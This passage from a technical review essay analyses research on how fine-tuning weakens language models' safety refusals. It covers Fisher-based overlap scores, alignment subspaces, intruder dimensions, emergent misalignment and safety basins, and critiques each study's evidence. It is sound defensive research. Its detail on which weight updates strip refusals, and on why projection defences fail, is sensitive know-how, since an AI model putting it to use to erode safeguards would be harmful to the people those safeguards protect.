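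This supports curvature-driven forgetting in general, but only weakly supports the bending mechanism. The second-order term in these experiments comes from the curvature of the old behaviour's loss within a single step. Bending would mostly increase the first-order term, because later steps would begin to conflict with the old behaviour as the path turned. In the two-weight example, the second-order term of the tenth step is only about a tenth of the first-order term. The Pythia result seems closer to a model taking finite steps across a sharp valley. It also comes from a very small model and does not involve refusals.

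A rival explanation does not require curvature. In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues study how fine-tuning on a few examples changes a model's outputs on other inputs. They consider the space spanned by the gradients of the model's outputs on the fine-tuning examples. They prove that if every direction in that space also affects the outputs on some other set of inputs, then fitting the examples must change those outputs too. Keeping the weight change small does not prevent this. Their tests on linear and simple non-linear models support the result.

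That requirement is hard to meet for refusals. If only d directions affect the answers to harmful requests, the condition can hold only while the fine-tuning gradients span at most d dimensions. A realistic dataset could easily exceed that, and Awasthi and colleagues note that the guarantee weakens as the number of examples grows. Their proof also assumes a squared-error loss, which language models do not ordinarily use. Still, first-order overlap can explain damage from small updates, so the drift theory has to be tested against this simpler account.

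### Whether the safety landscape moves

Repeated projection fails only if the safety-critical directions change, so their stability in practice matters. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026) report in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* that the loss landscape for harmful content largely keeps its shape. They fine-tuned three aligned models on the Dolly dataset and computed the loss on each test example before and after. The models had 7 or 8 billion weights and came from the Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. On the 330 harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues wrote, the correlations between the losses before and after fine-tuning were 0.85 to 0.99. On medical questions, they ranged from −0.47 to 0.86.

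They then examined the loss surface of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. Starting first from the original weights and then from the fine-tuned weights, they moved a short way along two directions derived from gradients on harmful and benign inputs. They computed the loss at each point of a 20 × 20 grid and compared how the two surfaces curved. They measured the difference as one minus the absolute correlation between the curvature patterns. It was 1.46% for harmful content and 20.37% for general instructions.

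Bach and colleagues infer that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour to less influential regions of weight space rather than erasing it. They use this to repair models by raising the loss on harmful examples while allowing the loss on ordinary ones to rise by at most 0.1. The update's direction is the gradient on harmful examples, shrunk along directions where the ordinary loss curves sharply. They report fewer harmful responses, with ordinary performance preserved or improved.

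If the landscape is this stable, that supports the case for repeated projection, because the directions to avoid stay roughly where they were as the model moves. It does not support the original argument that refusals should survive by themselves, since a model can still move a long way downhill when the shape of the landscape is fixed.

However, these measurements are too indirect to establish that stability. Bach and colleagues define the loss over the whole text of each example, so it may reflect how predictable the wording of a harmful request is more than how likely the model is to refuse it. A correlation also ignores changes in overall level and scale. The measurements cover only two directions out of billions, and a subspace could rotate a good deal outside those two. In contrast, *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found in its experiments that benign fine-tuning concentrates the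 safety-related Fisher curvature in late layers, which suggests that at least part of the geometry moves.

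## An overlap score compared with harmfulness on seven datasets

Springer and colleagues did not measure the curvature coupling, but they tested a simpler claim, that models lose more refusals when their updates overlap more with safety-critical directions. They computed an overlap score for seven datasets on two models and compared it with harmfulness. Under full fine-tuning, the score separated most of the damaging datasets from the others. It failed to do so with LoRA, and it missed the one harmless-looking dataset that other researchers had selected because fine-tuning on it breaks refusals.

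### How the score works

The score approximates the formula for the safety loss, ½ΔθᵀFΔθ. The full Fisher matrix F is far too large to compute for a model with billions of weights, so Springer and colleagues treat each weight matrix separately. They take 100 safe completions from BeaverTails, a public collection of answers with safety labels, and compute the gradient of each completion's log-probability with respect to the matrix. They flatten each gradient into a long vector and multiply it by a fixed random matrix R of plus and minus ones, which shortens it to 4,096 numbers and roughly preserves inner products (up to a constant factor). The shortened gradients give a Fisher matrix F of manageable size. After fine-tuning, they flatten the weight change into a vector Δw, shorten it with the same R, and compute

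overlap score = (RΔw)ᵀ F (RΔw)

They then average the scores of the matrices in each block of the network.

Apart from the error R introduces, the score is the average of (g · Δw)² over the 100 completions, where g is a completion's gradient. The inner product g · Δw estimates how much the change to that matrix raises or lowers the completion's log-probability. A high score therefore means the update strongly changes how likely the model is to give these safe answers.

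Squaring removes the sign, so an update that makes all 100 safe answers more likely scores as high as one that makes them less likely by the same amount. This doesn't matter in the theory, which assumes that the aligned model is already optimal and that any change makes it worse. In practice, extra training on refusals could produce a high score and a safer model.

Scoring each matrix separately also loses information about whether the effects of different matrices add or cancel. Suppose the changes to two matrices each shift a completion's log-probability by one unit. The square of the total shift is 4 if the two shifts have the same sign and 0 if they have opposite signs, but the separate scores add up to 2 in both cases. This loss may not matter much, since Batra and colleagues report an R² of 0.887 between the full Fisher matrix and a diagonal approximation, which ignores every interaction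 between weights.

The random projection is a more serious problem when overlaps are small. Even if an update is exactly orthogonal to a gradient, their shortened versions will have a squared cosine of about 1/4,096. A weight matrix with 2,048 rows and columns has 4.2 million entries, so the squared cosine expected by chance for the full-length vectors is about a thousand times smaller. An update could therefore overlap with a safe answer's gradient hundreds of times more than chance predicts and barely change the score.

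Springer and colleagues also use these Fisher matrices to check whether safety is concentrated in a few directions, and the eigenvalues fall steeply. Part of this fall is guaranteed, because 100 gradients can produce at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues out of 4,096. The fall within the first hundred is better evidence, since unrelated gradients of equal length would give nearly equal eigenvalues. But a few completions with unusually large gradients could produce a similar curve.

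### Results on the seven datasets

The two models were Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct. SamSum contains dialogues to summarise, and GSM8K contains grade-school maths problems. "Alpaca Top 100" contains 100 harmless instructions that an earlier group selected, using gradient matching, to weaken Llama 2's refusals. Two datasets contain bad advice, and "Pure Bad" contains 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. The table gives the harmfulness scores on the 520 AdvBench requests.

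| Dataset | Qwen, full | Llama, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| SamSum | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 at random | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K, 100 at random | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca Top 100 | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
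| Pure Bad | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

Llama with LoRA had a harmfulness score of 1.10 after training on SamSum or GSM8K, against 1.11 before, which contradicts Springer and colleagues' statement that "all fine-tuning increases harmfulness relative to the base model". The 0.01 difference is about five rating points in total across 520 answers, so refusals probably did not change. The other two harmless datasets, random Alpaca examples and Alpaca Top 100, also had little effect on this model's refusals, while the remaining three datasets clearly weakened them.

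Some of the gap between Qwen and Llama after training on the same mathematics problems may come from the learning rate, which Springer and colleagues set to 10⁻⁴ for Qwen and half that for Llama. They also made three passes through the data with LoRA but one with full fine-tuning, so comparing the columns does not isolate the effect of LoRA.

Under full fine-tuning, the overlap score was much higher for the two bad-advice datasets and Pure Bad than for SamSum, GSM8K and the random Alpaca examples. This is a real but small success, because a random ranking of the six datasets would put the three damaging ones on top one time in twenty. The second model adds less evidence than an independent test would, because it was tested on the same datasets. Springer and colleagues judge the separation from plots and give no correlation coefficient.

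The three high-scoring datasets are also the ones that contain harmful answers or bad advice. Springer and colleagues call the bad-advice datasets "seemingly benign", but someone who read a few examples could probably tell them from school mathematics. A geometric score would be most useful for finding harmless-looking data that weakens refusals, and Alpaca Top 100 is the only dataset here selected for this property. Full fine-tuning on it raised Llama's harmfulness to 3.70, compared with 1.76 for the random Alpaca examples, but its overlap score did not stand out clearly from those of the benign datasets.

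Springer and colleagues suggest that noise from the random projection and Alpaca's greater diversity compared with single-subject datasets may explain this miss. Either is possible, but the dataset is also a less reliable test case than it looks because its examples were chosen for a different model. With LoRA, it did slightly less damage to Llama than the random examples did. *When Safety Routing Breaks* also found comparable damage in its own experiments from subsets at both ends of a gradient ranking and from random subsets.

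Small differences in the table deserve little weight. A rating between 1 and 5 has a standard deviation of at most 2, so an average over 520 answers has a standard error of up to 0.09 from sampling alone. Training adds more noise. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) repeated each fine-tuning run with five random seeds. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with 1 billion weights complied with 73% or 82% of unsafe requests, depending on the seed. Qwen's four highest scores under full fine-tuning run from 3.68 to 3.98, and their order could easily change in a second run.

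### LoRA and intruder dimensions

With LoRA, the overlap score showed no clear relation to harmfulness. This is surprising for Llama, because its outcomes under LoRA were sharply divided. Springer and colleagues attribute the score's failure to "intruder dimensions", which Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) discovered in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*.

Any weight matrix is a sum of simple parts, each with an input direction and an output direction (its singular vectors) and a strength (its singular value). Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the ten strongest singular vectors of each fine-tuned matrix with all the singular vectors of the original. After full fine-tuning, each one almost always had a close match among the originals. LoRA often introduced strong new vectors, called intruder dimensions, with low cosine similarity to every original vector.

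Intruders seem to cause forgetting. In a Llama 2 model that had learned mathematics through LoRA, Shuttleworth and colleagues scaled the strongest intruder in each matrix down to 30% of its strength. This reduced forgetting by a third and lowered accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%. Weakening original singular vectors of similar strength instead increased forgetting. They measured forgetting on text like the model's original training data, so the experiment does not show that intruders weaken refusals.

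An intruder can be nearly orthogonal to every original singular vector and still lie within the span of directions the model already uses. For example, a vector spread evenly over 4,096 orthogonal directions lies entirely within their span, but its cosine with each of them is only 1/64.

Springer and colleagues propose that intruders change the weight matrix's leading directions, which makes overlap with a Fisher matrix from before fine-tuning less reliable. This could be right, but the connection is indirect, because the overlap score is computed from the gradients of safe answers and the weight change, not from the singular vectors of the weights. For a small update, the formula holds whether or not intruders appear. Intruders could make it inaccurate only if they came with weight changes large enough to alter the gradients.

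It is also unclear whether these models had many intruders, because Springer and colleagues did not count them. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, showed that an intruder appears only when the update to a layer exceeds a critical strength, which they could predict from the original weights to within a factor of two in 82% of cases. In their rank-256 LoRA models, trained for 1,000 steps, intruders appeared in 91% of layers in Mistral, 8–17% in Qwen and Llama, and 0% in OLMo-2. A LoRA run on 100 examples with Springer and colleagues' settings takes about 75 steps, at a lower learning rate and with a scaling setting that Shuttleworth and colleagues associate with fewer intruders.

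Bach and colleagues found that the loss landscape for harmful content kept its shape whichever fine-tuning method they used. If that holds beyond the few directions they examined, using LoRA should not by itself make a precomputed Fisher matrix useless.

Springer and colleagues add that LoRA may strengthen the curvature coupling, so that a first-order score is not enough. This explanation does not fit the test, because coupling affects the path of training and the score uses the weight change at the end of that path, which already includes any bending toward safety directions. Only a score based on the first gradient would miss the bending. The score used in the test can still fail if the Fisher matrix has changed, if the update is too large for the quadratic formula, or if the approximations are too rough.

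### Timing and size

Springer and colleagues present the score as a way to assess risk in advance, and say that it needs only the fine-tuning dataset and a precomputed Fisher matrix. But the formula contains Δw, so the developer has to fine-tune the model before computing the score, and can then test the new model directly on the 520 harmful requests. The score could still help explain a bad result or locate the damage, but it does not predict the result before training.

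Other measures are available earlier. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) tracks the weights' cumulative drift toward danger directions during training. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung et al. (2026) compare the fine-tuning data with the data used for alignment. They report that high similarity weakens safeguards and that low similarity reduces the harmfulness score by up to 10.33%. This comparison needs no training, but it requires access to the alignment data.

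The score also combines an update's size with its direction. Doubling an update's length quadruples its score without changing its angle to any safety-critical direction. Suppose one update has length 1 and a curvature of 4 along its direction, and another has length 3 and a curvature of 1. Their scores are 4 and 9, and the second is probably more dangerous, but at equal length the first would do four times as much damage.

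Including size is reasonable if the aim is to predict total damage. It is a confound if the aim is to learn whether overlap matters. Springer and colleagues do not report the lengths of their updates, so the high-scoring datasets may simply have moved the weights further. Examples that all push the same way produce a longer update than examples whose effects partly cancel, which might explain the low score of the varied Alpaca Top 100 as well. (GSM8K is narrow and also scored low, so this can't be the whole explanation.)

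The size of an update alone can matter a great deal. When Xie and Alanwar halved the learning rate for Mistral, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 1.12 instead of 4.71, and the model learned its new task just as well.

### A size-matched test

A fairer test would scale each finished update to a common length, add it to the aligned model's original weights, and measure refusals. Repeating this at several lengths would show how quickly each direction does damage. If updates with higher overlap still reduced refusals more at equal length, their direction would matter. The original score would mostly have been measuring size if that ordering disappeared. Scaling an update down may undo what the model learned, so the test should also measure accuracy on the new task.

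The overlap measure also needs to be independent of the update's length. Dividing ΔθᵀFΔθ by the squared length of the update gives the average curvature along its direction. Dividing again by tr(F)/n, the average for a random direction, gives a ratio that is 1 at chance level. The random projection is unnecessary because a computer can take the inner product of the update with each of the 100 gradients directly. Using all the weights at once would keep the interactions between matrices. Recording the sign of each inner product would show whether the safe answers became more or less likely.

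Random updates with the same length and rank in every matrix would provide a control. The test would also need several seeds and many more harmless datasets, including matched pairs such as Alpaca Top 100 and the random Alpaca examples.

Xie and Alanwar's experiments show how informative such matching can be. They applied a LoRA update to only the Mistral layers where it exceeded the critical strength and, separately, to only the remaining layers, keeping the update's total length the same. Perplexity rose from 4.9 to 9,340 in the first case and to 39 in the second. They did not measure refusals.

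*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) comes closer to a size-free measure for safety. It uses a direction in the model's activations that matters for refusals, since removing it cuts the refusal rate from 92–99% to 2–6%, while removing a random direction changes nothing. Updates from few-sample fine-tuning attacks were 2.1 to 2.5 times as strong along this direction as along a random one, which is clearly above chance. Springer and colleagues report no equivalent test of whether moving the weights along their top Fisher eigenvectors makes a model stop refusing.

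## Removing the safety part of a finished update: tests on five models

To test whether a subspace matters for refusals, researchers can split a finished update into the parts inside and outside the subspace, add only one part to the aligned model, and measure how the model behaves. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) did this in *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct*, using a subspace derived from alignment training instead of the Fisher matrix. Harmful training weakened refusals even though no more of its update fell in this subspace than expected by chance. However, the subspace's leading directions had unusually strong effects on both maths skill and harmfulness. The version they presented at the ICLR conference (2026) has a more cautious title, *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, and adds tests with a second kind of safety training.

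### How to split an update

The method starts from the alignment difference, which is the aligned model's weights minus those of its base model. For each weight matrix, the k strongest output directions among the singular vectors of this difference span the alignment subspace. (The paper's text calls them right singular vectors, but its formulas use the left ones, which are the output directions.)

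Let U be the matrix whose columns are these k directions. The projection onto the subspace is P = UUᵀ, and any later update Δ to the same weight matrix splits into two parts:

Δ = PΔ + (I − P)Δ

Adding only PΔ to the aligned model keeps the part of the update inside the subspace, and adding only (I − P)Δ removes that part. Ponkshe and colleagues set k to between 1% and 99% of the matrix's smaller dimension. Their controls were subspaces of the same size, built either from randomly chosen singular vectors of the alignment difference or from a random matrix.

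They fine-tuned the aligned versions of Llama-3.2 1B, Llama-2 7B and Qwen-2.5 1.5B, 3B and 7B, making one pass through each dataset. The useful dataset was 20,000 maths problems from MetaMathQA, and the harmful one was 4,000 unsafe examples from BeaverTails. A third dataset mixed maths with 20% harmful examples. They measured maths skill as accuracy on GSM8K, and harmfulness as the average rating, from 1 to 5, that GPT-4o-mini gave the models' answers to AdvBench requests.

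### A chance-level share and weaker refusals

The energy-kept ratio is the share of the update's squared length inside the subspace, ‖PΔ‖²/‖Δ‖². If the subspace spans k of a weight matrix's M output directions, a random update has an expected share of k/M. This is the d/n rule from the null model, because restricting the outputs this way leaves k/M of the matrix's dimensions.

Ponkshe and colleagues found that the ratio grew linearly with k. It was about the same for the leading alignment directions and both kinds of random subspace, and it differed little between useful and harmful training. By this measure, the updates behaved as they would if the reassuring argument's randomness premise were true.

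Refusals weakened all the same. Harmful training raised the harmfulness score from 1.30 to 2.12 in Qwen-2.5 7B and from 1.74 to 3.41 in Llama-2 7B. A developer who approved updates because their share in the alignment subspace was no higher than chance would have approved these. Chance-level overlap with a chosen subspace is therefore no guarantee that refusals survive. (Ponkshe and colleagues do not report harmfulness after training on maths alone, so this is evidence about the measure more than about benign fine-tuning.)

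Low overlap has also been a misleading guide to ordinary forgetting. In the LoRA experiments in *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026), models that learned several tasks in sequence forgot more when the tasks' gradient subspaces were further apart. The paper attributes this to the choice of tasks, because the more diverse tasks were also easier to forget.

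The energy-kept ratio is also too coarse to show that an update avoids every safety-critical direction. Qwen-2.5 7B has weight matrices with 3,584 rows and columns, which gives each one 12.8 million dimensions. Even the smallest subspace that Ponkshe and colleagues tested, with 1% of the output directions, covers about 125,000 of those dimensions. If an update put 0.01% of its squared length along one safety-critical direction in that subspace, that would be nearly 1,300 times the share expected by chance, but the ratio would rise only from about 0.98% to 0.99%.

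The number format may also have made the updates look more random. Ponkshe and colleagues loaded the models in bfloat16, which has about two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, while a typical step at their learning rate is at most about 0.00001. If the weights stayed in this format during training, rounding would have cancelled most steps for all but the smallest weights. This could have scattered the update across many directions and moved the ratio towards the value expected by chance. Repeating one run in 32-bit precision would show whether this happened.

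### Keeping the leading directions

The share of an update that lies in a subspace does not determine how large an effect that part has. The table compares the leading directions with a subspace built from a random matrix. The maths rows come from models trained on maths, and the harmfulness rows come from models trained on harmful data.

| Model and score | No update | Leading 25% kept | Random 25% kept | Leading 50% kept | Random 50% kept | Whole update |
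|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B, maths | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B, harmfulness | 1.30 | 1.56 | 1.40 | 1.66 | 1.48 | 2.12 |
| Llama-3.2 1B, maths | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.2 1B, harmfulness | 2.80 | 3.29 | 3.05 | 3.51 | 3.34 | 4.07 |

In Llama-3.2 1B, the leading quarter of the directions restored 35% of the gain in maths and 39% of the rise in harmfulness. A random quarter restored 17% and 20%. The two parts of the update were about the same length, so the difference comes from their direction. This comparison controls for size, which the overlap-score test by Springer and colleagues did not, but it uses a different subspace.

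Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the leading directions make a model sensitive to updates in general and have no special connection with safety. They write that these directions amplify helpful and harmful behaviour equally. The claim about harmful behaviour is well supported. In all five models, keeping the leading quarter restored 32–46% of the rise in harmfulness, compared with 4–20% for a random quarter.

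The evidence on maths is weaker. In the two smallest models, keeping the leading quarter of the directions gave scores three or four percentage points higher than keeping a random quarter. In the other three, the difference was one point either way, which is within sampling error for GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. When more directions were kept, the leading ones usually had a small advantage. They probably help with maths in the larger models, but the tables do not show that the two effects are equal.

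The fractions can also mislead. With 99% of the directions kept, Qwen-2.5 7B had a harmfulness score of 1.84, well below the 2.12 it had with the whole update. A likely reason is that the percentage refers to the smaller dimension of each matrix. Some of this model's feed-forward matrices have 18,944 output directions but only 3,584 input directions, so keeping "99%" means keeping 3,548 of the 18,944 output directions, which hold about 19% of a random update to the matrix.

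### Removing them from a mixed update

The mixed dataset is a more realistic test, because someone who fine-tunes a model may not know that the data contain harmful examples. Ponkshe and colleagues report that maths accuracy and harmfulness fell together as they removed more directions. If harmfulness depended on the alignment subspace and maths did not, removing the part of the update in that subspace would have restored refusals with little loss of maths accuracy. Removing the leading directions reduced maths accuracy faster than removing random ones.

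The section describes removing the part of the update inside the subspace, but the accompanying table seems to show the results of keeping it. The table's caption calls the projection "parallel", which is the paper's term for keeping that part. The scores support the caption, because they move from those of the aligned model towards those of the fully fine-tuned one as the fraction in the column heading increases from 0.01 to 0.99. If the fraction were the share removed, they would move the other way.

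The table appears to repeat the keeping experiment on mixed data, with only the plots showing removal. If its columns gave the share left after removing the leading directions, the "leading" rows should have lower scores than the random rows, since Ponkshe and colleagues say that removing the leading directions damages maths more. The "leading" rows mostly have equal or higher scores. The next table gives some of the values, read as results of the keeping experiment.

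| Model and score, mixed data | No update | Leading 25% kept | Random 25% kept | Leading 50% kept | Random 50% kept | Whole update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B, maths | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B, harmfulness | 1.30 | 1.55 | 1.40 | 1.60 | 1.48 | 1.96 |
| Llama-3.2 1B, maths | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.2 1B, harmfulness | 2.80 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 3.05 | 3.19 | 3.60 |

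In Qwen-2.5 7B, the leading directions added harmfulness but no maths skill beyond what random ones added, while in Llama-3.2 1B they added maths skill but no extra harmfulness. Neither result fits the idea that the directions strengthen both abilities equally. Most of the differences in harmfulness are between 0.1 and 0.2 on a five-point scale, and sampling error alone could account for a good part of that.

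Some entries also look like copying errors. For Llama-2 7B, the leading directions and the random matrix have the same harmfulness scores to two decimal places in all five columns. In the main text of the 2025 version, the maths scores for Qwen-2.5 1.5B with the leading directions match those from the maths-only experiment, but the appendix lists different scores.

The effect of removing part of an update can't be calculated by subtracting the effect of keeping only that part from the effect of the whole update, because the effects are not additive. After purely harmful training, keeping a random half of the directions in Llama-2 7B restored only about a quarter of the rise in harmfulness, so two such halves would account for only half of the total. The quadratic formula for the safety loss predicts roughly a quarter, because halving an update's inner product with each gradient quarters its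 square.

Ponkshe and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations for their results. In Qwen-2.5 1.5B and 3B, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, varied by about one percentage point across all the projections. The models refused only 3–6% of harmless requests, so a lower harmfulness score did not come from refusing everything. The researchers also projected ten layers of Qwen-2.5 1.5B one at a time, and none of these projections separated safety from maths.

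### Which updates overlap with which

So far the subspace has come from the alignment difference. Ponkshe and colleagues also asked whether useful and harmful updates have leading directions in common, using a measure called mode subspace overlap (MSO). For each of two matrices, they take the fewest leading output directions that hold a chosen share of the squared length, such as 50%. If the resulting subspaces have dimensions a and b, and the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning them, then

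MSO = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(a, b)

The numerator sums the squares of all inner products between the two sets of vectors. MSO is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 if one contains the other. For random subspaces of a d-dimensional space, the numerator averages ab/d, so the chance level is max(a, b)/d.

For example, a line rising at 45 degrees from a horizontal plane in three-dimensional space has an MSO of 0.5 with that plane, because half the squared length of a vector along the line lies in the plane. This is below the chance level for a plane and a line in three dimensions, which is 2/3. In a matrix with 3,584 output directions, the chance level is 0.01 for two subspaces of 36 dimensions and 0.5 for two of 1,792.

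Ponkshe and colleagues compared the useful update, the harmful update and the alignment difference in pairs. Every pair overlapped more than expected by chance. The useful and harmful updates overlapped most, and this pattern held across layers and models. They argue that a safety subspace, if one exists, should appear in the overlap between the harmful update and the alignment difference, since the two change safety in opposite directions.

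That inference is weaker than it looks, because the pairs differ in more than their content. The useful and harmful updates both come from short training runs (about 125 steps for the harmful one) that started from the same weights and used the same settings. The alignment difference comes from the developer's much longer training, which also taught the model to follow instructions and answer in a chat format. Two short runs from the same starting point might overlap more regardless of what they taught. Comparing two harmful datasets would help separate these explanations.

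MSO also does not measure the input side of an update. If two updates change the same output direction but respond to orthogonal input directions, their MSO is 1 even though the updates are orthogonal. In the earlier formula for gradient overlap, MSO measures something like the error-signal factor alone. The energy-kept ratio has the same limitation.

Even so, these results count against the randomness premise, because maths training and harmful training share leading output directions more than random updates would. The results are still consistent with the chance-level energy-kept ratio. Suppose an update's leading directions hold 10% of its squared length and overlap with the alignment subspace five times as much as chance predicts, while the rest overlaps at chance. If the subspace contains 1% of the output directions, the ratio would be 1.4% instead of 1%. Lines at those two values would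 be hard to tell apart on a plot that runs from 0 to 100%.

Ponkshe and colleagues also applied MSO to activations, using 5,000 prompts from each of three datasets, one of maths problems and two of harmful content. Activations from the maths prompts overlapped with those from the harmful prompts more than expected by chance, and sometimes more than those from the two harmful sets overlapped with each other.

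A high MSO is poor evidence against a small safety subspace, because two 500-dimensional subspaces that share 499 directions and differ only in one that controls refusals have an MSO of 0.998. A single activation direction can matter a great deal, as the experiments on removing a refusal direction showed. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that such directions exist in a given model, but argue that this does not imply a stable subspace that serves only safety.

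### Other ways to find a safety subspace

The alignment difference is a crude guide to safety-critical directions. Its strongest directions are those in which alignment training moved the weights furthest, and training may move the weights a long way in directions that hardly affect refusals. These directions can therefore differ from the leading Fisher directions, so the failure to isolate safety in the subspace they span doesn't refute the claim that safety-related curvature is concentrated in the leading Fisher directions.

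To get a difference more specific to safety, Ponkshe and colleagues trained Llama-3.2 1B and Llama-2 7B on safety data with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer the better of two answers. They report the same conclusions, but the models were never very safe. DPO reduced Llama-3.2 1B's harmfulness score only from 4.13 to 3.41, and training on the mixed data then raised it to 3.65. Such a small rise makes it hard to compare subspaces. With a quarter of the directions kept, the score was 3.48 for the leading directions and 3.49 for random ones.

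Other methods, which search for individual weights, neurons or layers, also give unstable results. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) applied each of four such methods to ten safety datasets. They measured overlap as the number of components selected in every dataset divided by the number selected in at least one. With the gradient-based pruning score that Wei and colleagues used, the overlap for the top 1% of weights in Llama-2-7B-Chat was 0.29. Excluding the weights most important for ordinary instructions lowered it to 0.18. Li, Su and colleagues conclude that current methods do not find a stable safety region that is independent of the data.

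But a ratio of 0.29 is far higher than chance would produce. If ten sets each contained a random 1% of the weights, the expected ratio would be around 10⁻¹⁹. The sets found with different datasets share a substantial core of weights, but differ in the rest. Those differences are a problem for a defence that needs exact boundaries, but they are little evidence that safety has no location in the weights.

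Two other approaches offer more hope of separating safety from general ability. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) builds a subspace from the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into more interpretable components. According to the paper, safety-related directions become "readily separable" in this form.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad data makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. Pruning a sparse set of weights reduced this effect and largely preserved general ability, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. Pruning weights identified with one kind of bad data often also reduced the misalignment caused by another kind.

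These results are reasons to read the conclusion of Ponkshe and colleagues narrowly, although they do not test the alignment subspace, and emergent misalignment is not the same as lost refusals. Ponkshe and colleagues tested particular linear subspaces, mostly built from weight differences, and found none that served safety alone, but they did not show that no such subspace exists. Some defences treat the part of an update in the alignment subspace as safe and remove the rest. Others project each step during training, which the experiments on finished updates do not directly test.

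### What misaligned models have in common

Research on emergent misalignment appears to contradict Ponkshe and colleagues, because it finds shared structure in harmful updates. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* (Arturi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that different narrow tasks update overlapping low-rank subspaces of the weights, according to Nadaf's summary in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026).

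The two findings are compatible. Arturi and colleagues compared misaligned models with one another, while Ponkshe and colleagues compared harmful updates with a useful update and the alignment difference. Harmful updates can overlap heavily in a subspace that isn't specific to harm, since useful updates may overlap with it too. Springer and colleagues cite Arturi and colleagues for the claim that unrelated updates are nearly orthogonal, which is odd because overlap between updates from different tasks suggests the opposite.

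Some of what misaligned models share does affect their behaviour. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. In each model they ranked the attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, by how strongly they were linked to misalignment. The same three heads were in the top five for all three models. When they replaced the contributions of the top five with those of the original model, misaligned answers fell from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial model and from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical one.

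Nadaf's measurements suggest that much of the overlap is not specific to harmful data. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Nadaf computed the weight-space direction that most favours misaligned answers over aligned ones, and compared it with the gradient directions from several kinds of training text. The cosine was 0.019 for insecure code, which can cause emergent misalignment, 0.023 for ordinary chat, and 0.0000029 for a random direction. Harmless chat therefore overlapped with the misalignment direction slightly more than insecure code did, and about 8,000 times as much as a random direction. This is stronger evidence against the randomness premise than the MSO results are, though it concerns misaligned answers in general rather than refusals.

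Nadaf also tried to repair finished updates by removing the part that lay in a "persona" subspace, found by contrasting the model's activations on prompts that described the speaker as reckless with its activations on prompts that described the speaker as careful. This part made up only 0.3% of the weight change, and removing it from three misaligned models did not selectively reduce their misalignment. Nadaf attributes the failure to the choice of subspace, which overlapped with the misalignment direction only about as much as expected by chance.

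Fine-tuning updates were about a hundred times more concentrated in a different subspace, built from the finished updates of the misaligned models. Some of that concentration is expected, because the subspace came from updates of the same kind. Still, the same training can look random in one subspace and highly structured in another, so a chance-level result may only mean that the researcher chose the wrong subspace. Nadaf has not yet tested whether removing the concentrated part from a finished update repairs the model.

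## Harmful updates that are orthogonal to the alignment direction

Contrary to the reassuring argument, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *AsFT* that a model keeps refusing harmful requests when its weights move along the alignment difference, which they call the alignment direction, and stops refusing when they move orthogonally to it. Their method, Anchoring Safety in Fine-Tuning (AsFT), penalises the orthogonal part of each update and clearly reduces harmful answers. Their explanation is less convincing, because almost every update is orthogonal to any one fixed direction. The penalty probably works mainly by keeping the update small.

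### The safety basin

The idea builds on an experiment by Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*. They moved the weights of four aligned 7- or 8-billion-parameter models in random directions and measured the attack success rate on 80 AdvBench requests. They scaled the perturbations by layer, so a perturbation of size 0.1 is a tenth of the length of that layer's weight vector. Refusals stayed about as reliable as before up to a certain size, which differed between models, and then collapsed almost at once, although the models still wrote fluently. They call the region where refusals hold a safety basin. General ability, by contrast, declined gradually from the start.

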